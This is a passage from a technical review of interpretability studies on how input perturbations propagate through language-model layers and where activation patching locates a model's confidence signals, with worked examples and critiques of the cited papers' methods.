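The first factor is the sensitivity of the log-probability to the vector, and the second is the distance between the two vectors. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance grew from near 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last, while the sensitivity fell. The product of the two still rose. Liu and Chu conclude that language models push apart prompts with the same meaning, whereas an image classifier they trained brought pictures of the same kind of object closer together.

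This is weaker evidence than it appears. The inequality only limits how large the estimated change in log-probability can be. If the gradient is (1, 0) and the vectors differ by (0, 70), the limit is 70 but the estimated change is 0, because the vectors differ only in a direction that doesn't affect the estimate. The comparison with the image classifier is also uneven, because Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's vectors to length one before measuring distance, but their formula for language models doesn't do this. Residual-stream vectors usually grow with depth, so the distance between two of them would tend to grow even if the angle between them stayed the same.

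*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026) shows how much this scaling matters, using a very small perturbation. The study changed only how the tokeniser split the text, for example by feeding in "prob" and "able" instead of the single token "probable". It measured how far this moved the vector at the last token of programming prompts in OLMo-2-7B, at checkpoints throughout training. As training progressed, the average displacement shrank at every plotted layer except the final one, where it grew. Typos produced the same pattern.

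Jain and colleagues interpret this as the model learning to treat equivalent inputs alike in its early and middle layers while remaining sensitive to the differences between them at the end. However, they note that their "final layer" differs from the one before it only by a normalisation. The displacement of essentially the same vector therefore shrank when measured before normalisation and grew when measured after it. No attention or MLP block acts between the two measurements, so the growth must come from the rescaling. As with entropy, whether a perturbation appears to grow or fade across the layers depends on whether the researcher normalised the vectors.

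### When noisier text becomes easier to predict

In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared six perturbations in four GPT-2 models and two small Qwen2.5 models, using 300 Wikipedia passages. The perturbations were replacing random characters, simulating keyboard typos, replacing random tokens, replacing whole words, substituting synonyms, and shuffling the tokens within a stretch of text. The researchers measured how much the generated text changed by counting the edits needed to turn one continuation into the other and dividing by the length of the longer one. They also measured the average negative log-likelihood per token. The table gives the results for the smallest GPT-2, whose negative log-likelihood on clean text was 3.92 nats.

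| Perturbation | Change in generated text, 30% noise | Change in generated text, 50% noise | Negative log-likelihood, 30% noise | Negative log-likelihood, 50% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.883 | 0.932 | 7.21 | 6.73 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.796 | 0.852 | 7.19 | 6.96 |
| Random tokens | 0.577 | 0.669 | 8.57 | 10.24 |
| Random words | 0.569 | 0.661 | 7.38 | 8.56 |
| Synonyms | 0.421 | 0.543 | 5.43 | 6.07 |
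| Shuffling | 0.387 | 0.507 | 6.02 | 6.93 |

When Chan and colleagues raised the share of random characters from 30% to 50%, the generated text diverged further from the original, but the negative log-likelihood fell from 7.21 to 6.73 nats. Keyboard typos had a similar effect. Negative log-likelihood, unlike entropy, depends on which tokens occur, so the drop does not necessarily mean that the model became more confident again.

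Negative log-likelihood and entropy can move in opposite directions. Suppose the model gives an ordinary word a probability of 0.97 and three other tokens 0.01 each, but noise makes one of those three appear. The negative log-likelihood is 4.61 nats and the entropy is 0.17 nats. If the model then adapts to the noise in the context by spreading its probability evenly over the four tokens, this lower confidence reduces the negative log-likelihood to 1.39 nats, whichever token appears, and raises the entropy to 1.39 nats.

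The GPT-2 result may have a similar explanation. Heavy noise breaks words into short tokens, often single characters, and there are far fewer characters than words. A model that spread its probability evenly over 80 characters would have a negative log-likelihood of only 4.4 nats per character. The noise also changes the number of tokens, so the averages at 30% and 50% cover different units of text. Random token replacement doesn't have this effect, because the replacements come from the whole vocabulary, and the negative log-likelihood kept rising in that case.

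The choice of replacement tokens mattered, as well as their number. Chan and colleagues also used HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to find the replacement tokens that most increase the negative log-likelihood. At 30% noise in the smallest GPT-2, HotFlip raised the negative log-likelihood to 11.03 nats, compared with 8.52 for random tokens in the same positions. It was more disruptive than random replacement in all six models. A curve of confidence against the percentage of altered tokens might therefore look quite different for another kind of alteration.

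Chan and colleagues compared the clean and perturbed activations at each layer of the smallest GPT-2 using centred kernel alignment, a similarity score that is 1 when the two sets of vectors have the same arrangement up to rotation and scaling. Similarity was lowest for random characters and typos, and stayed fairly high for shuffling. But the score compares the vectors position by position, and only token replacement and shuffling preserve the number of tokens. For the other perturbations, they cut both texts to 128 tokens, which made the lengths equal but didn't line up the words. The low similarity for typos may therefore come partly from comparing different words.

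For the same reason, Chan and colleagues limited their patching tests to token replacement and shuffling. They restored the clean output of one attention head at a time and measured how much of the change in negative log-likelihood this reversed. Recovery was higher for heads that tend to raise the probability of the token they attend to, with rank correlations of 0.74 for token replacement and 0.60 for shuffling. Controlling for the head's layer and the size of its weights changed these to 0.73 and 0.51. They don't conclude that copying causes the recovery, since these heads may have more influence on the output in general.

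They also report changes in "entropy", by which they mean attention entropy. It rose most in induction heads. A head can spread its attention more widely without making the next-token prediction less certain.

### Disrupting the solution and leaving the problem alone

In their study of Belief-Trajectory Energy, Ying and colleagues kept each problem unchanged and instead disrupted the text of its solution. In Llama 3.1 8B, this tended to shrink the change in prediction from one layer to the next in the central layers and substantially increased it in the last few. The problems were the same, so harder problems can't explain the late increase. It may occur because disrupted text often continues in unexpected ways, so the last layers have to revise the prediction more.

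Belief-Trajectory Energy also uses JSD, but it compares neighbouring layers within one run, whereas Han and colleagues compare two runs at the same layer. Suppose the clean prediction goes from (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1) between two layers, while the perturbed prediction goes the other way. The JSD between the layers is 0.253 nats in each run, so Belief-Trajectory Energy is the same for both. The JSD between the runs is 0.253 nats at both layers, and the entropy difference is zero at both.

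Smaller steps in the central layers could mean that those layers changed the logits less, or that the distribution was already more concentrated, in which case the same change in logits would produce a smaller JSD. Plotting the entropy of both runs alongside the steps would help distinguish these explanations. The paper's text doesn't specify how the researchers disrupted the solutions, so it is unclear whether the pattern would hold for a single typo.

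### Changes that appear only in the late layers

The effect of a perturbation on the probability of a specific answer often appears late. *Hallucination-R1* (2026), a study of how paraphrases cause factual errors, uses the logit lens to compare the log-probabilities of the right answer and the wrong answer the model gave after a paraphrase. The gap between these log-probabilities was similar for the original and paraphrased questions in the early and middle layers. In the later layers, the gap grew in favour of the right answer for the original question, while a wrong answer such as "film" or "English" became more probable than the right one for the paraphrase. These are illustrative cases in which the paraphrase was known to change the answer, so the results for the two questions had to differ by the last layer. They don't show how often the difference appears that late.

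A late change in the preference between two answers is compatible with the maths study, in which the two runs diverged as early as layer 9 on average. The first divergence layer is the first layer at which the runs have different top tokens, even if those tokens have little probability and nothing to do with either answer. Two nearly flat distributions can have different top tokens and a JSD close to zero.

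*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) reports a larger test, using a perturbation that changes the input's meaning. Qwen2.5-7B answered 2,500 questions with and without an instruction not to use the expected word, for example "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. Despite the instruction, the model used the word in 5% of samples when its probability without the instruction was below 0.2, and in 44% when that probability was 0.8 or more.

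Under the normalised logit lens, the probability of the forbidden word was near zero up to layer 21 of this 28-layer model, with or without the instruction. After that layer, the probabilities in the two conditions diverged. The table shows the average probability at the final layer for words that the model was very likely to say.

| Outcome with the instruction | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
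|---|---|---|
| Model avoids the word | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| Model uses the word | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Part of this contrast follows from the definition, because the model uses a word when its probability is high. The two groups looked nearly the same without the instruction, which is more informative. Rana also estimated how much each component added to the forbidden word's logit. At layer 27, the last layer (counting from 0), the MLP added 12.4 when the model used the word and 9.7 when it avoided it. Attention subtracted 0.8 and 1.2, respectively.

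Rana then patched vectors from the run without the instruction into the run with it, at the position of the answer. This had almost no effect before layer 18. When the model had avoided the forbidden word, patching raised the word's probability by an average of 0.24 at layer 26 and 0.38 at layer 27. The layer 27 figure necessarily follows from the method, because replacing the final vector reproduces the other run's output. When the model had used the word, patching lowered its probability, by up to 0.15 at layer 24. In these cases the instruction seems to have made the word more likely. A direct comparison supports this, because the instruction raised the word's probability in 27% of the failures and 13% of the successes.

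The model attended more to the forbidden word than to the words "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes, so this pattern of attention does not explain why it failed.

None of these figures measures entropy. If "Paris" falls from 0.93 to 0.22, the remaining probability might sit on one alternative, which would mean high confidence, or spread over hundreds, which would mean low confidence. The paper also reports two bugs in its code. In the first version, the lens applied the final normalisation twice at the last layer, and patching reused stored values that earlier patches had altered. Rana reran every experiment and now checks that the last-layer lens reproduces the model's output exactly and that an empty patch leaves the output unchanged. Both checks are quick to run, and any study of entropy trajectories could use them.

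A small change in format sometimes matters more than the wording. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked models how many times "apple" appeared in a list of ten. Llama 3.2 3B answered 14 when spaces separated the words, but answered correctly when commas, line breaks or vertical bars did. The difference appeared in the MLP at layer 26 of 28, which favoured the wrong answer by 1.75 logits with spaces and the right answer by 2.1 to 4.1 logits with the other separators.

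Paraphrasing the instruction gave less tidy results. The table lists the most likely number under the logit lens before and after layer 26, and the model's answer.

| Wording | Before layer 26 | After layer 26 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| "How many" | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| List first | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Tally | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Simple | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Only the original wording produced 14. Two others gave a different wrong answer and two gave the right one, although Venkatesh concludes that the counting error survives most rewordings. The original and "How many" versions had the same leading number before layer 26 but gave different final answers, so what the layer does must depend on more than the leading number. In the "Tally" version, the leading number was still wrong after layer 26 and became right only in the last layers.

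The model seems to have kept the count even when it answered wrongly, since a simple linear probe could recover it almost perfectly from most layers. However, the number of words in these lists was also their length, so the probe may have measured length instead. The study used a single prompt for each condition and tracked which number ranked highest. Finding out whether the model was nearly certain of "14" or barely preferred it over "10" would require the full distribution at each layer.

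### Perturbing the last vector to estimate confidence

Researchers can also use perturbations to measure confidence. If a small push to the model's internal state changes its answer, the answer was probably uncertain. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, apply this idea to the last residual-stream vector and leave the prompt unchanged. For each token in an answer, they find the direction that lowers the token's probability fastest and push the vector along it in five steps, up to a distance of 20. They record how the output changes, including its entropy and how large a push is needed to make another token the top prediction. A small neural network then uses these features to estimate whether the answer is correct.

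Only the unembedding acts on the vector after this point, so the size of the required push has a simple form. If the top token $t$ leads a rival $r$ by a logit margin $m$, and $d$ is the direction of the push, scaled to length one, the rival catches up at a distance of

$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{m}{(u_r - u_t)\cdot d},$$

where $u_r$ and $u_t$ are the two tokens' rows of the unembedding matrix. With a margin of 3 and a denominator of 0.5, the distance is 6. The required push is thus the ordinary logit margin divided by the rate at which the push closes it. It adds information about the geometry of the unembedding, but it doesn't test whether the earlier layers would reach the same answer from a slightly different input.

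The method worked well on four models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, its expected calibration error was 0.058 to 0.065 and its AUROC was 0.77 to 0.83. Across MMLU and two other question sets, its calibration error was on average about 55% lower than that of the strongest earlier method. It did less well when the models wrote free-form answers, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.71. On two of the four models, an earlier method that fine-tunes the model to judge its own answers did better.

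The unperturbed entropy was one of the most influential features, and higher entropy pointed towards a wrong answer. A larger required push pointed towards a correct answer. Training the same network on only the unperturbed features would show how much the pushes add. Khanmohammadi and colleagues suggest pushing vectors in earlier layers as a next step. This would be closer to the effect of a typo, because the remaining layers could then correct or amplify the disturbance.

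## Where do patching experiments place confidence?

The patching tests on reworded maths problems measured whether a patch restored the right answer. A few other studies measured the effect of patching on confidence itself, and they locate confidence in different places. One finds that the confidence a model states depends on the line break just after its answer. In another, patching the position of the stated number changes almost nothing. A third finds that a probe's estimate of whether the model knows the answer depends on much the same sites as the answer does. The studies used different models and prompts, but the disagreement may be due more to the different kinds of confidence they measured.

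### Two accounts of how a model rates its answer

Kumaran and colleagues compare two hypotheses about verbal confidence. The just-in-time hypothesis is that the model computes its confidence only when prompted for it, by looking back at the question and answer. The cached-retrieval hypothesis is that the model evaluates the answer as soon as it is complete, stores the result at a nearby token and retrieves it later.

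To distinguish the two, their prompt gives the question, then the model's earlier answer, then a newline, then the instructions. The instructions list ten ratings from "No chance" to "Almost certain" and end with a colon, after which the model gives its rating. A position in a transformer can't use text that comes later, so the newline's vector can't depend on the request for a rating. If that vector carries confidence, the model must have computed it before the request.

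The prompt's first sentence weakens this a little. It introduces what follows as a question and the model's earlier answer, which might be enough to make the model check that answer. The experiments show that the model evaluates its answer before it reads the request, but not that it would do so in conversations without such an introduction.

### Five interventions in Gemma 3 27B

The main experiments used TriviaQA questions and Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. Kumaran and colleagues began with steering. They computed a direction by taking the average residual-stream vector for 25 answers rated "Almost certain" and subtracting the average for 25 answers rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the direction doesn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding it at the newline raised the model's confidence ratings, and subtracting it lowered them.

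The patching experiment replaced the embeddings of the answer tokens with averages from other questions, which pushed the rating down to the lowest class. It then restored one clean vector at a time. Restoring the newline at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence. For example, if a rating had fallen from 0.95 to 0.05, this would bring it back to about 0.27. Restoring the token after the newline recovered −1.4%, meaning confidence fell slightly further.

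For noising, the necessity test described earlier, they put an average vector at one position in an otherwise clean run.

| Intervention | Newline after the answer | Final colon | Token after the newline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Strongest at layers 21–25 | Strongest at layers 30–35 | No effect |
| Patching | Partial recovery, peak at layer 25 | Nearly full recovery in late layers | No recovery |
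| Noising | Partial disruption, peak at layer 25 | Partial disruption after layer 30 | No effect |
| Swapping | Rating moves towards the donor's, peak at layer 26 | Same, at later layers | No effect |

The nearly full recovery at the final colon is expected, so the order in which the two positions matter is more informative. The newline matters first, and the colon matters about five to ten layers later. We would expect this order if the model stores information at the newline and retrieves it at the colon.

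The swapping experiment tests whether patching the newline works only because it restores the content of the answer. Kumaran and colleagues took the newline vector from one question (the donor) and inserted it into the run on another, matching the two for length. Vectors from low-confidence questions lowered high ratings, and vectors from high-confidence questions raised low ones. Swaps between questions with the same confidence level also brought in content from a different question, but they shifted the ratings less. This is the paper's strongest evidence that the newline carries confidence itself.

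A large intervention can also disrupt a model just by pushing vectors outside their normal range. The stronger steering went beyond the natural variation between questions, although the paper reports that all its interventions stayed well within it. At the newline, the steered vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.992 to 0.994 to the originals, while the natural range starts at 0.998. General disruption is still an unlikely explanation, because shifts of the same size at the next token had no effect.

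### Tracing the route from answer to rating

The fifth intervention, attention blocking, stops one position from attending to another. When Kumaran and colleagues stopped the final colon from attending to the question and answer, about 10% of ratings changed, no more than in a control. The model therefore doesn't seem to evaluate the answer by attending to it directly from the colon.

Blocking the colon from reading the newline also had no effect at first. More than a hundred tokens separate the two in the prompt, and any of them could pass the information along. With a much shorter prompt for a number from 0 to 9, blocking the same link changed up to 21% of ratings, with the peak at layers 30 to 36. Blocking the newline from reading the answer changed about 20%, at layers 22 to 28. These results suggest that information moves from the answer to the newline and then to the colon.

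These results don't fully exclude a version of the just-in-time account in which the model evaluates the answer after the request, but at the instruction tokens rather than the colon. In a further test with the long prompt, 70% of ratings changed when no later token could read the answer. Letting only the newline read it reduced this to 40%, still far above the 10% in the control. The newline evidently carries a good part of the signal, but the other later tokens must supply some of it too. Kumaran and colleagues describe cached retrieval as the dominant route but not the only one.

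### What the newline adds to token probabilities

The six log-probability measures mentioned earlier explained 10% of the variance in Gemma's ratings. The newline vector from layer 40 explained a further 38% when added to the regression. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that verbal confidence reflects an assessment of how well the answer fits the question, not just how probable its tokens were.

The 38% is a rough figure. In a separate analysis with different regression settings, the newline vector explained about 75% of the variance by itself. The regressions were also linear, so if ratings depended nonlinearly on token probabilities, some of that relationship would be attributed to the vector. Layer 40 is also well past the layers where changing the newline had the most effect, so some of what the regression picks up there may never influence the rating.

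The causal evidence on this point is more convincing. The model produces the first answer token at the colon just before the answer, so the colon's vector determines that token's probability. Steering, patching and noising at the colon all left the confidence rating unchanged. If verbal confidence were mainly a readout of the signal that picks the answer, at least one of these interventions should have changed the rating.

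### Other models and redundant copies

The experiments gave similar results in Qwen2.5-7B, though steering had a weaker effect. In Gemma, the results also mostly held for maths problems and MMLU, but the swapping effect on MMLU was not statistically significant. The trend there came mainly from putting high-confidence vectors into low-confidence questions. Kumaran and colleagues suggest this may be because Gemma gave mostly high ratings on MMLU.

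The third model, Magistral Small, has 24 billion parameters and reasons at length before it answers. Patching and swapping at the newline worked as they had in Gemma, but noising the newline had no effect. Linear probes showed that information about confidence built up over the reasoning trace and was about as easy to decode at the trace's last token as at the newline. When the newline was noised, the final colon could presumably still get this information from the trace. The patching experiment had corrupted the question and the entire response, including the trace, so the patched newline was the only clean source. This is a real example of the case described earlier, in which either of two components is enough.

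Gemma can hold redundant copies of its confidence signal even without a reasoning trace. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed the model its own answer and asked whether it was correct. They used $d'$, a sensitivity score, to measure how well its replies separated right answers from wrong ones. A $d'$ of 0 means the replies carry no information. Corrupting the answer lowered $d'$ from 1.17 to 0.09, and restoring the newline at layer 30 raised it to 0.89, a recovery of 74%. Noising the newline alone had no effect. Noising the last answer token at layer 27 left a $d'$ of 0.82, and noising both left 0.31, so the newline matters mainly when the other copy is damaged.

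In the same model, noising the newline disrupts a confidence rating but not a yes-or-no judgement of the same kind of answer. An experiment that used only noising and only yes-or-no judgements would have missed the newline's role.

### Patching the stated number

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, reach a conclusion that seems to conflict with this. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B to reason about a factual question, answer it and then state a confidence $p$ between 0 and 1. The reward was $2p - p^2$ for a right answer and $-p^2$ for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is $q$, the expected reward is

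$$q(2p - p^2) - (1-q)p^2 = 2pq - p^2,$$

which is highest when $p = q$. A model that is right 60% of the time earns 0.36 on average by stating 0.6 and only 0.27 by stating 0.9. Training cut the expected calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy hardly changed (34.5% before and 35.8% after).

The trained model's per-token predictions differed from the original model's mainly at the confidence digit. But Guo and colleagues found that patching the vectors at the digit positions had almost no effect, while patching random positions in the reasoning had a considerably larger effect on average. They conclude that the model assembles its confidence over the whole reasoning trace and only expresses it at the digit. They also trained a second model to write an "uncertain" marker while reasoning. Patching the marker's position had some effect in that model, but less than patching random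 reasoning positions.

They describe this evidence as suggestive because each patch changed only one token's vector. There are at least three ways to reconcile it with the Gemma results.

The first is which position was patched. A transformer predicts each token from the position before it, so Gemma produces the rating at the final colon. If Guo and colleagues patched the digit's own position, the patch could affect only later tokens, not the digit. If they patched the position before it, a null result would be much more surprising, because a patch there in the last layers replaces almost everything the digit depends on. Their description of the experiment doesn't make clear which position or which layers they patched. It also doesn't mention a test at the end of the answer, where we would expect an effect based on the Gemma results.

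The reasoning trace is another likely reason. The main Gemma experiments allowed no reasoning, so the model could judge its answer only from the question and a few answer tokens. Llama wrote out its reasoning first. Results from Magistral show that a trace can hold copies of the confidence signal, so no single position is necessary. But the newline in Magistral still carried confidence despite the trace, since patching and swapping at that position still worked.

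Training could matter too, because Llama was specifically trained to state its confidence and Gemma was not, but the evidence for this is weaker. Guo and colleagues used centred kernel alignment to compare the vectors at the digit positions before and after training, and the score stayed close to 1 at every layer. Training thus seems to have sharpened a signal that was already there. But the vectors at the digit could be similar even if the model came to rely more on its reasoning, so patching the untrained model in the same way would be a more direct test.

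The larger effect of patching random reasoning positions also needs a control, because replacing a vector in the middle of an argument can disrupt the text that follows, and that alone might change the stated confidence. Swaps between reasoning traces with the same stated confidence, like those in the Gemma study, would show how much of the effect is specific to confidence.

### Tracing a probe's estimate

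In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) locate a kind of confidence that never appears in the model's output. For each question, they sampled 32 answers and recorded the share that were correct. They then trained a simple classifier, or probe, to predict this share from the last-layer vector at the end of the question, before the model answered. The probe's output is called P(IK), for "probability that I know". The study covered eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters.

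One study used causal tracing to test whether the same parts of a network produce the answer and the information about whether it is right. For questions such as "What is the religion of Abdullah Ahmad Badawi?", the researchers set the embeddings of the subject's tokens to zero and then restored clean activations one site at a time. If the hypothesis holds, each restoration should recover the probability of the right answer and the probe's output to the same degree.

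For most questions, this prediction explained more than 60% of the variance in that probability across sites. In 403 of 414 cases, it did significantly better than predictions with the sites randomly shuffled, at the 5% level. The important sites formed two clusters, one at the subject's tokens in the earlier layers and one at the last token in the later layers. Meng and colleagues had found the same two clusters when they traced factual recall.

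Teplica and colleagues also ran two kinds of ablation. In the first, they set the output of one attention or MLP block at a time to zero. The change in the probe's output predicted the change in accuracy better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset. The median share of variance explained was 33%. In the second, they removed random sets of blocks and used regression to estimate each block's effect on accuracy and on the probe's output. The two sets of estimates were related in 31 of 32 cases, but often weakly. The squared correlations in the paper's appendix range from 0.06 to 0.53, with a median of 0.20.

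This supports substantial overlap, but part of that overlap follows from the experiment's design. The probe's input is the same last-layer vector from which the model produces its first answer token. Erasing the subject removes information that both the probe and the answer depend on, and any restoration that repairs the vector will tend to help both. The overlap would arise even if separate components computed the answer and the confidence from the same recalled facts.

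In one exception, a question about who owns Google Street View, restoring the token "Google" raised the probe's estimate but lowered the probability of the right answer (also "Google") below its level with the corrupted input. The two kinds of information also often reached the last position through attention heads in different layers. The causal tracing left out questions on which the clean model gave the right answer a probability of 5% or less. These include the cases where a model is confidently wrong, which would best show how confidence differs from correctness.

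The probe also estimates whether the model is likely to know the answer before it has given one, while a verbal confidence rating at the newline can reflect the finished answer. The error-detection study in Gemma compared two such signals. At layer 30, the direction that best predicted whether the model would accept its own answer had a cosine similarity of only 0.007 with the direction for P(IK). Random directions in 5,376 dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so this doesn't show any special separation, but it is evidence against the two being the same signal.

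### Confidence as readiness to commit

The patching results at the newline show where a model's stated confidence comes from, but not what it represents. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) suggests that it is closer to a willingness to commit to the answer than to an estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct.

In this study, a model first answers a question and rates its confidence. It then sees its answer again and decides whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". The model doesn't know about this second step when it gives the rating. Kumaran measures how well the rating predicts each outcome and takes the difference:

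$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}.$$

A positive value means that the rating predicts the model's later decision better than it predicts the truth. Across 46 combinations of eight models, four datasets and different prompts and rating formats, the difference averaged 0.16 for verbal confidence and close to zero for confidence based on the probabilities of the answer options. Several of these models, including GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B, are far larger than the ones in the patching studies. The pattern also held in models that reason before answering.

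A positive difference doesn't by itself show that verbal confidence is about commitment. Suppose the rating is a noisy estimate of correctness, and the model abstains whenever the rating falls below 0.5. The rating would then predict abstention perfectly and correctness only moderately. To deal with this, Kumaran removed the part of verbal confidence that option probabilities could predict. In the four models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). This fits the commitment account, as long as option probabilities capture nearly all the evidence the model has about being right. However, mistaken beliefs about which answers are right would produce the same pattern.

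Kumaran then trained a linear probe at the position right after the answer in Gemma 4 31B, before the second prompt. It predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but correctness with only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the answer, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53. The comparison between decision and correctness is uneven, because the decision depends only on the model and the prompt. Correctness also depends on facts the model may not have, so no probe could predict the errors that the model has no way of detecting. The rise from 0.68 to 0.94 is more informative, since it suggests that much of the decision forms once the answer is complete.

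A steering test adds causal evidence. In the vectors after the answer, Kumaran took the direction that separates high confidence ratings from low ones and removed the part it shared with option probabilities. Steering the model towards low confidence along the remaining direction, at the end of the second prompt, made it abstain more often. Steering along the part specific to option probabilities also changed how often it abstained, so the decision to abstain draws on more than one signal.

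In the Gemma 3 study, a patch counted as successful if it restored the model's original rating, so restoring "Almost certain" for a wrong answer would count as full recovery. The newline is therefore a good candidate for where the model stores its assessment of an answer, but the experiments don't show that this assessment is accurate.

### Three targets

| Quantity | What it describes | Main sites found |
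|---|---|---|
| Output entropy | How open the next token is | Last-layer neurons, which respond to signals from earlier layers |
| P(IK) probe | Whether the model is likely to answer correctly | Subject tokens in earlier layers, last token of the question in later layers |
| Verbal confidence | How sure the model says it is of a finished answer | Newline after the answer in the middle layers, then the final colon; in reasoning models, the trace as well |

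A patching study can identify only the sites that affect the outcome it measures, and first-token entropy, the model's rating of its finished answer, and its P(IK) estimate can change independently. A typo might make several phrasings of an answer equally likely, which would raise first-token entropy without changing the model's rating of the finished answer. An unfamiliar name might lower the P(IK) estimate even though the model then states a wrong answer with full confidence.

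Some sites in the table are positions in the text and others are components of the network, so findings of both kinds can be true. *Wired for Overconfidence*, which looks for components, attributes inflated verbal confidence to a compact circuit and reports that intervening on it improved calibration considerably. Such a circuit could write the confidence signal to the newline or read it at the colon.

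How far the locations differ is still uncertain, because none of these studies traced all three quantities in the same model on the same prompts. The studies also erased the answer or the subject completely instead of introducing a typo or a paraphrase, so they show which locations can carry confidence but not where a small change in wording alters it. Kumaran and colleagues say they did not test small paraphrases of the confidence prompt. A direct comparison would run a question with and without a typo, patch the same sites in both runs, and record the output entropy, the probe's estimate and the stated confidence each time.

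## Why do localisation results disagree between methods?

Two studies that measure the same kind of confidence may place it in different parts of a network because they use different corrupted prompts or outcome measures. Components can also duplicate or modify one another in ways that patching one site at a time won't reveal. Sometimes the methods test different things, and both results can be right. Most of the evidence comes from tasks about names and facts in open-weight models of up to 14 billion parameters, so applying it to confidence takes some inference.

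### Noise, replacement words and windows

Zhang and Nanda repeated the factual-recall experiment in GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of prompts, corrupting the subject either with random noise or by replacing it with a similar subject. They then restored MLP outputs at the last subject token, five layers at a time. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak almost disappeared with replacement subjects. Across window sizes, the noise peak was two to five times as high as the replacement peak. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, replacement gave the stronger peak.

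To look for an explanation, they used a task that also appears in several later studies. GPT-2 Small reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had identified the attention heads responsible in 2023. S-Inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which name is repeated, and Name Mover heads in later layers attend to the other name and copy it.

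On clean prompts, an average of 58% of the Name Movers' attention went to the correct name. With noise on the repeated name, their attention was split between the two names (26% and 21%). Restoring the S-Inhibition heads recovered the whole logit difference when the prompt was corrupted with a replacement name, but only 49% of it when the prompt was corrupted with noise. The noise seems to have disrupted the Name Movers as well, so they could only partly use the restored signal.

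Results also depend on which word is corrupted. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", patching identified at most one of the three Name Movers. When they corrupted the first two names, almost every version of the method identified all three. Similarly, a typo in a question's subject and a typo in its verb could point to different components of the same model without either result being wrong.

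Changing the outcome measure can reverse the result of a comparison. The table shows the total effect of patching MLPs at the last subject token, divided by the total effect at the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Measured by probability | Measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

In three of the four versions the last subject token matters more than the middle ones, and in the fourth it matters less.

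Restoring several layers together also exaggerates a peak. Zhang and Nanda found that for windows of three, five and ten layers, the peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects. Reporting both the peak and the sum shows how much of the peak appears only when the layers are restored together.

### Duplicate and dependent sites

Suppose the signal for an answer passes through two sites, A and B, and the logit difference between that answer and its rival is 4 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The table shows three ways the logit difference could depend on A and B.

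| Dependence | Both clean | Only one clean | Neither clean | Recovery from restoring one | Loss from corrupting one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 4 | 4 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Each adds its share | 4 | 2 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Both are needed | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

Restoring a single site and corrupting a single site therefore lead to opposite conclusions in the first and last rows. If single-site recoveries add up to well over 100%, the sites may duplicate each other. A researcher has to patch both sites at once to confirm this.

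Measuring effects in probability can make independent sites look redundant. Suppose the model is choosing between only two tokens, and sites A and B each add 6 to a logit difference that starts at −2. Restoring one site brings the difference to 4, halfway to the clean value of 10, but raises the probability of the right token from 12% to 98%, so either site seems to be enough. If the difference starts at −10 instead, restoring one site raises the probability only to 1.8%, while restoring both raises it to 88%, so both sites seem necessary. Entropy can distort the results in the same way because it also depends nonlinearly on the logits.

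A network can also compensate for damage, as when the backup heads described earlier take over from a head that fails. The two copies of Gemma 3's error-detection signal may be another example, but corrupting them didn't show whether the second copy was active all along or grew stronger after the damage.

Holding the other component at its clean output would help to distinguish compensation from duplication. A larger loss would mean the other component had been compensating, while a loss that stays near zero would mean it already carried a duplicate.

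Normalisation can also look like self-repair. If the final residual-stream vector is the sum of two perpendicular contributions of equal length, removing one shortens the vector by a factor of 1.41. The final normalisation then increases the logits from the other by 41%, even though no component has responded to the removal. Freezing the divisor at its original value, as Stolfo and colleagues did for entropy neurons, would remove this effect.

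### Interactions that single-site patching misses

Circuit studies often measure each head's effect separately and assume this effect stays the same when other heads change. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) explains why single-site patching generally can't test this assumption.

They consider a head A that feeds a head B, and summarise their outputs as the numbers $a$ and $b$. When a researcher patches A, head B recomputes its output from the new value. When the researcher patches B, head A keeps its clean value. These experiments therefore reach only some combinations of $a$ and $b$. For example, suppose both clean values are 0 and B normally copies A, so that $b = a$. Two possible mechanisms for the outcome are

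$$Y_1 = a + 2b, \qquad Y_2 = a + 2b + a(b-a).$$

The extra term in $Y_2$ is zero whenever $a = 0$ or $b = a$, which covers every combination that single-site patching reaches.

| Experiment | $a$ | $b$ | $Y_1$ | $Y_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch A, let B recompute | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Patch B | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
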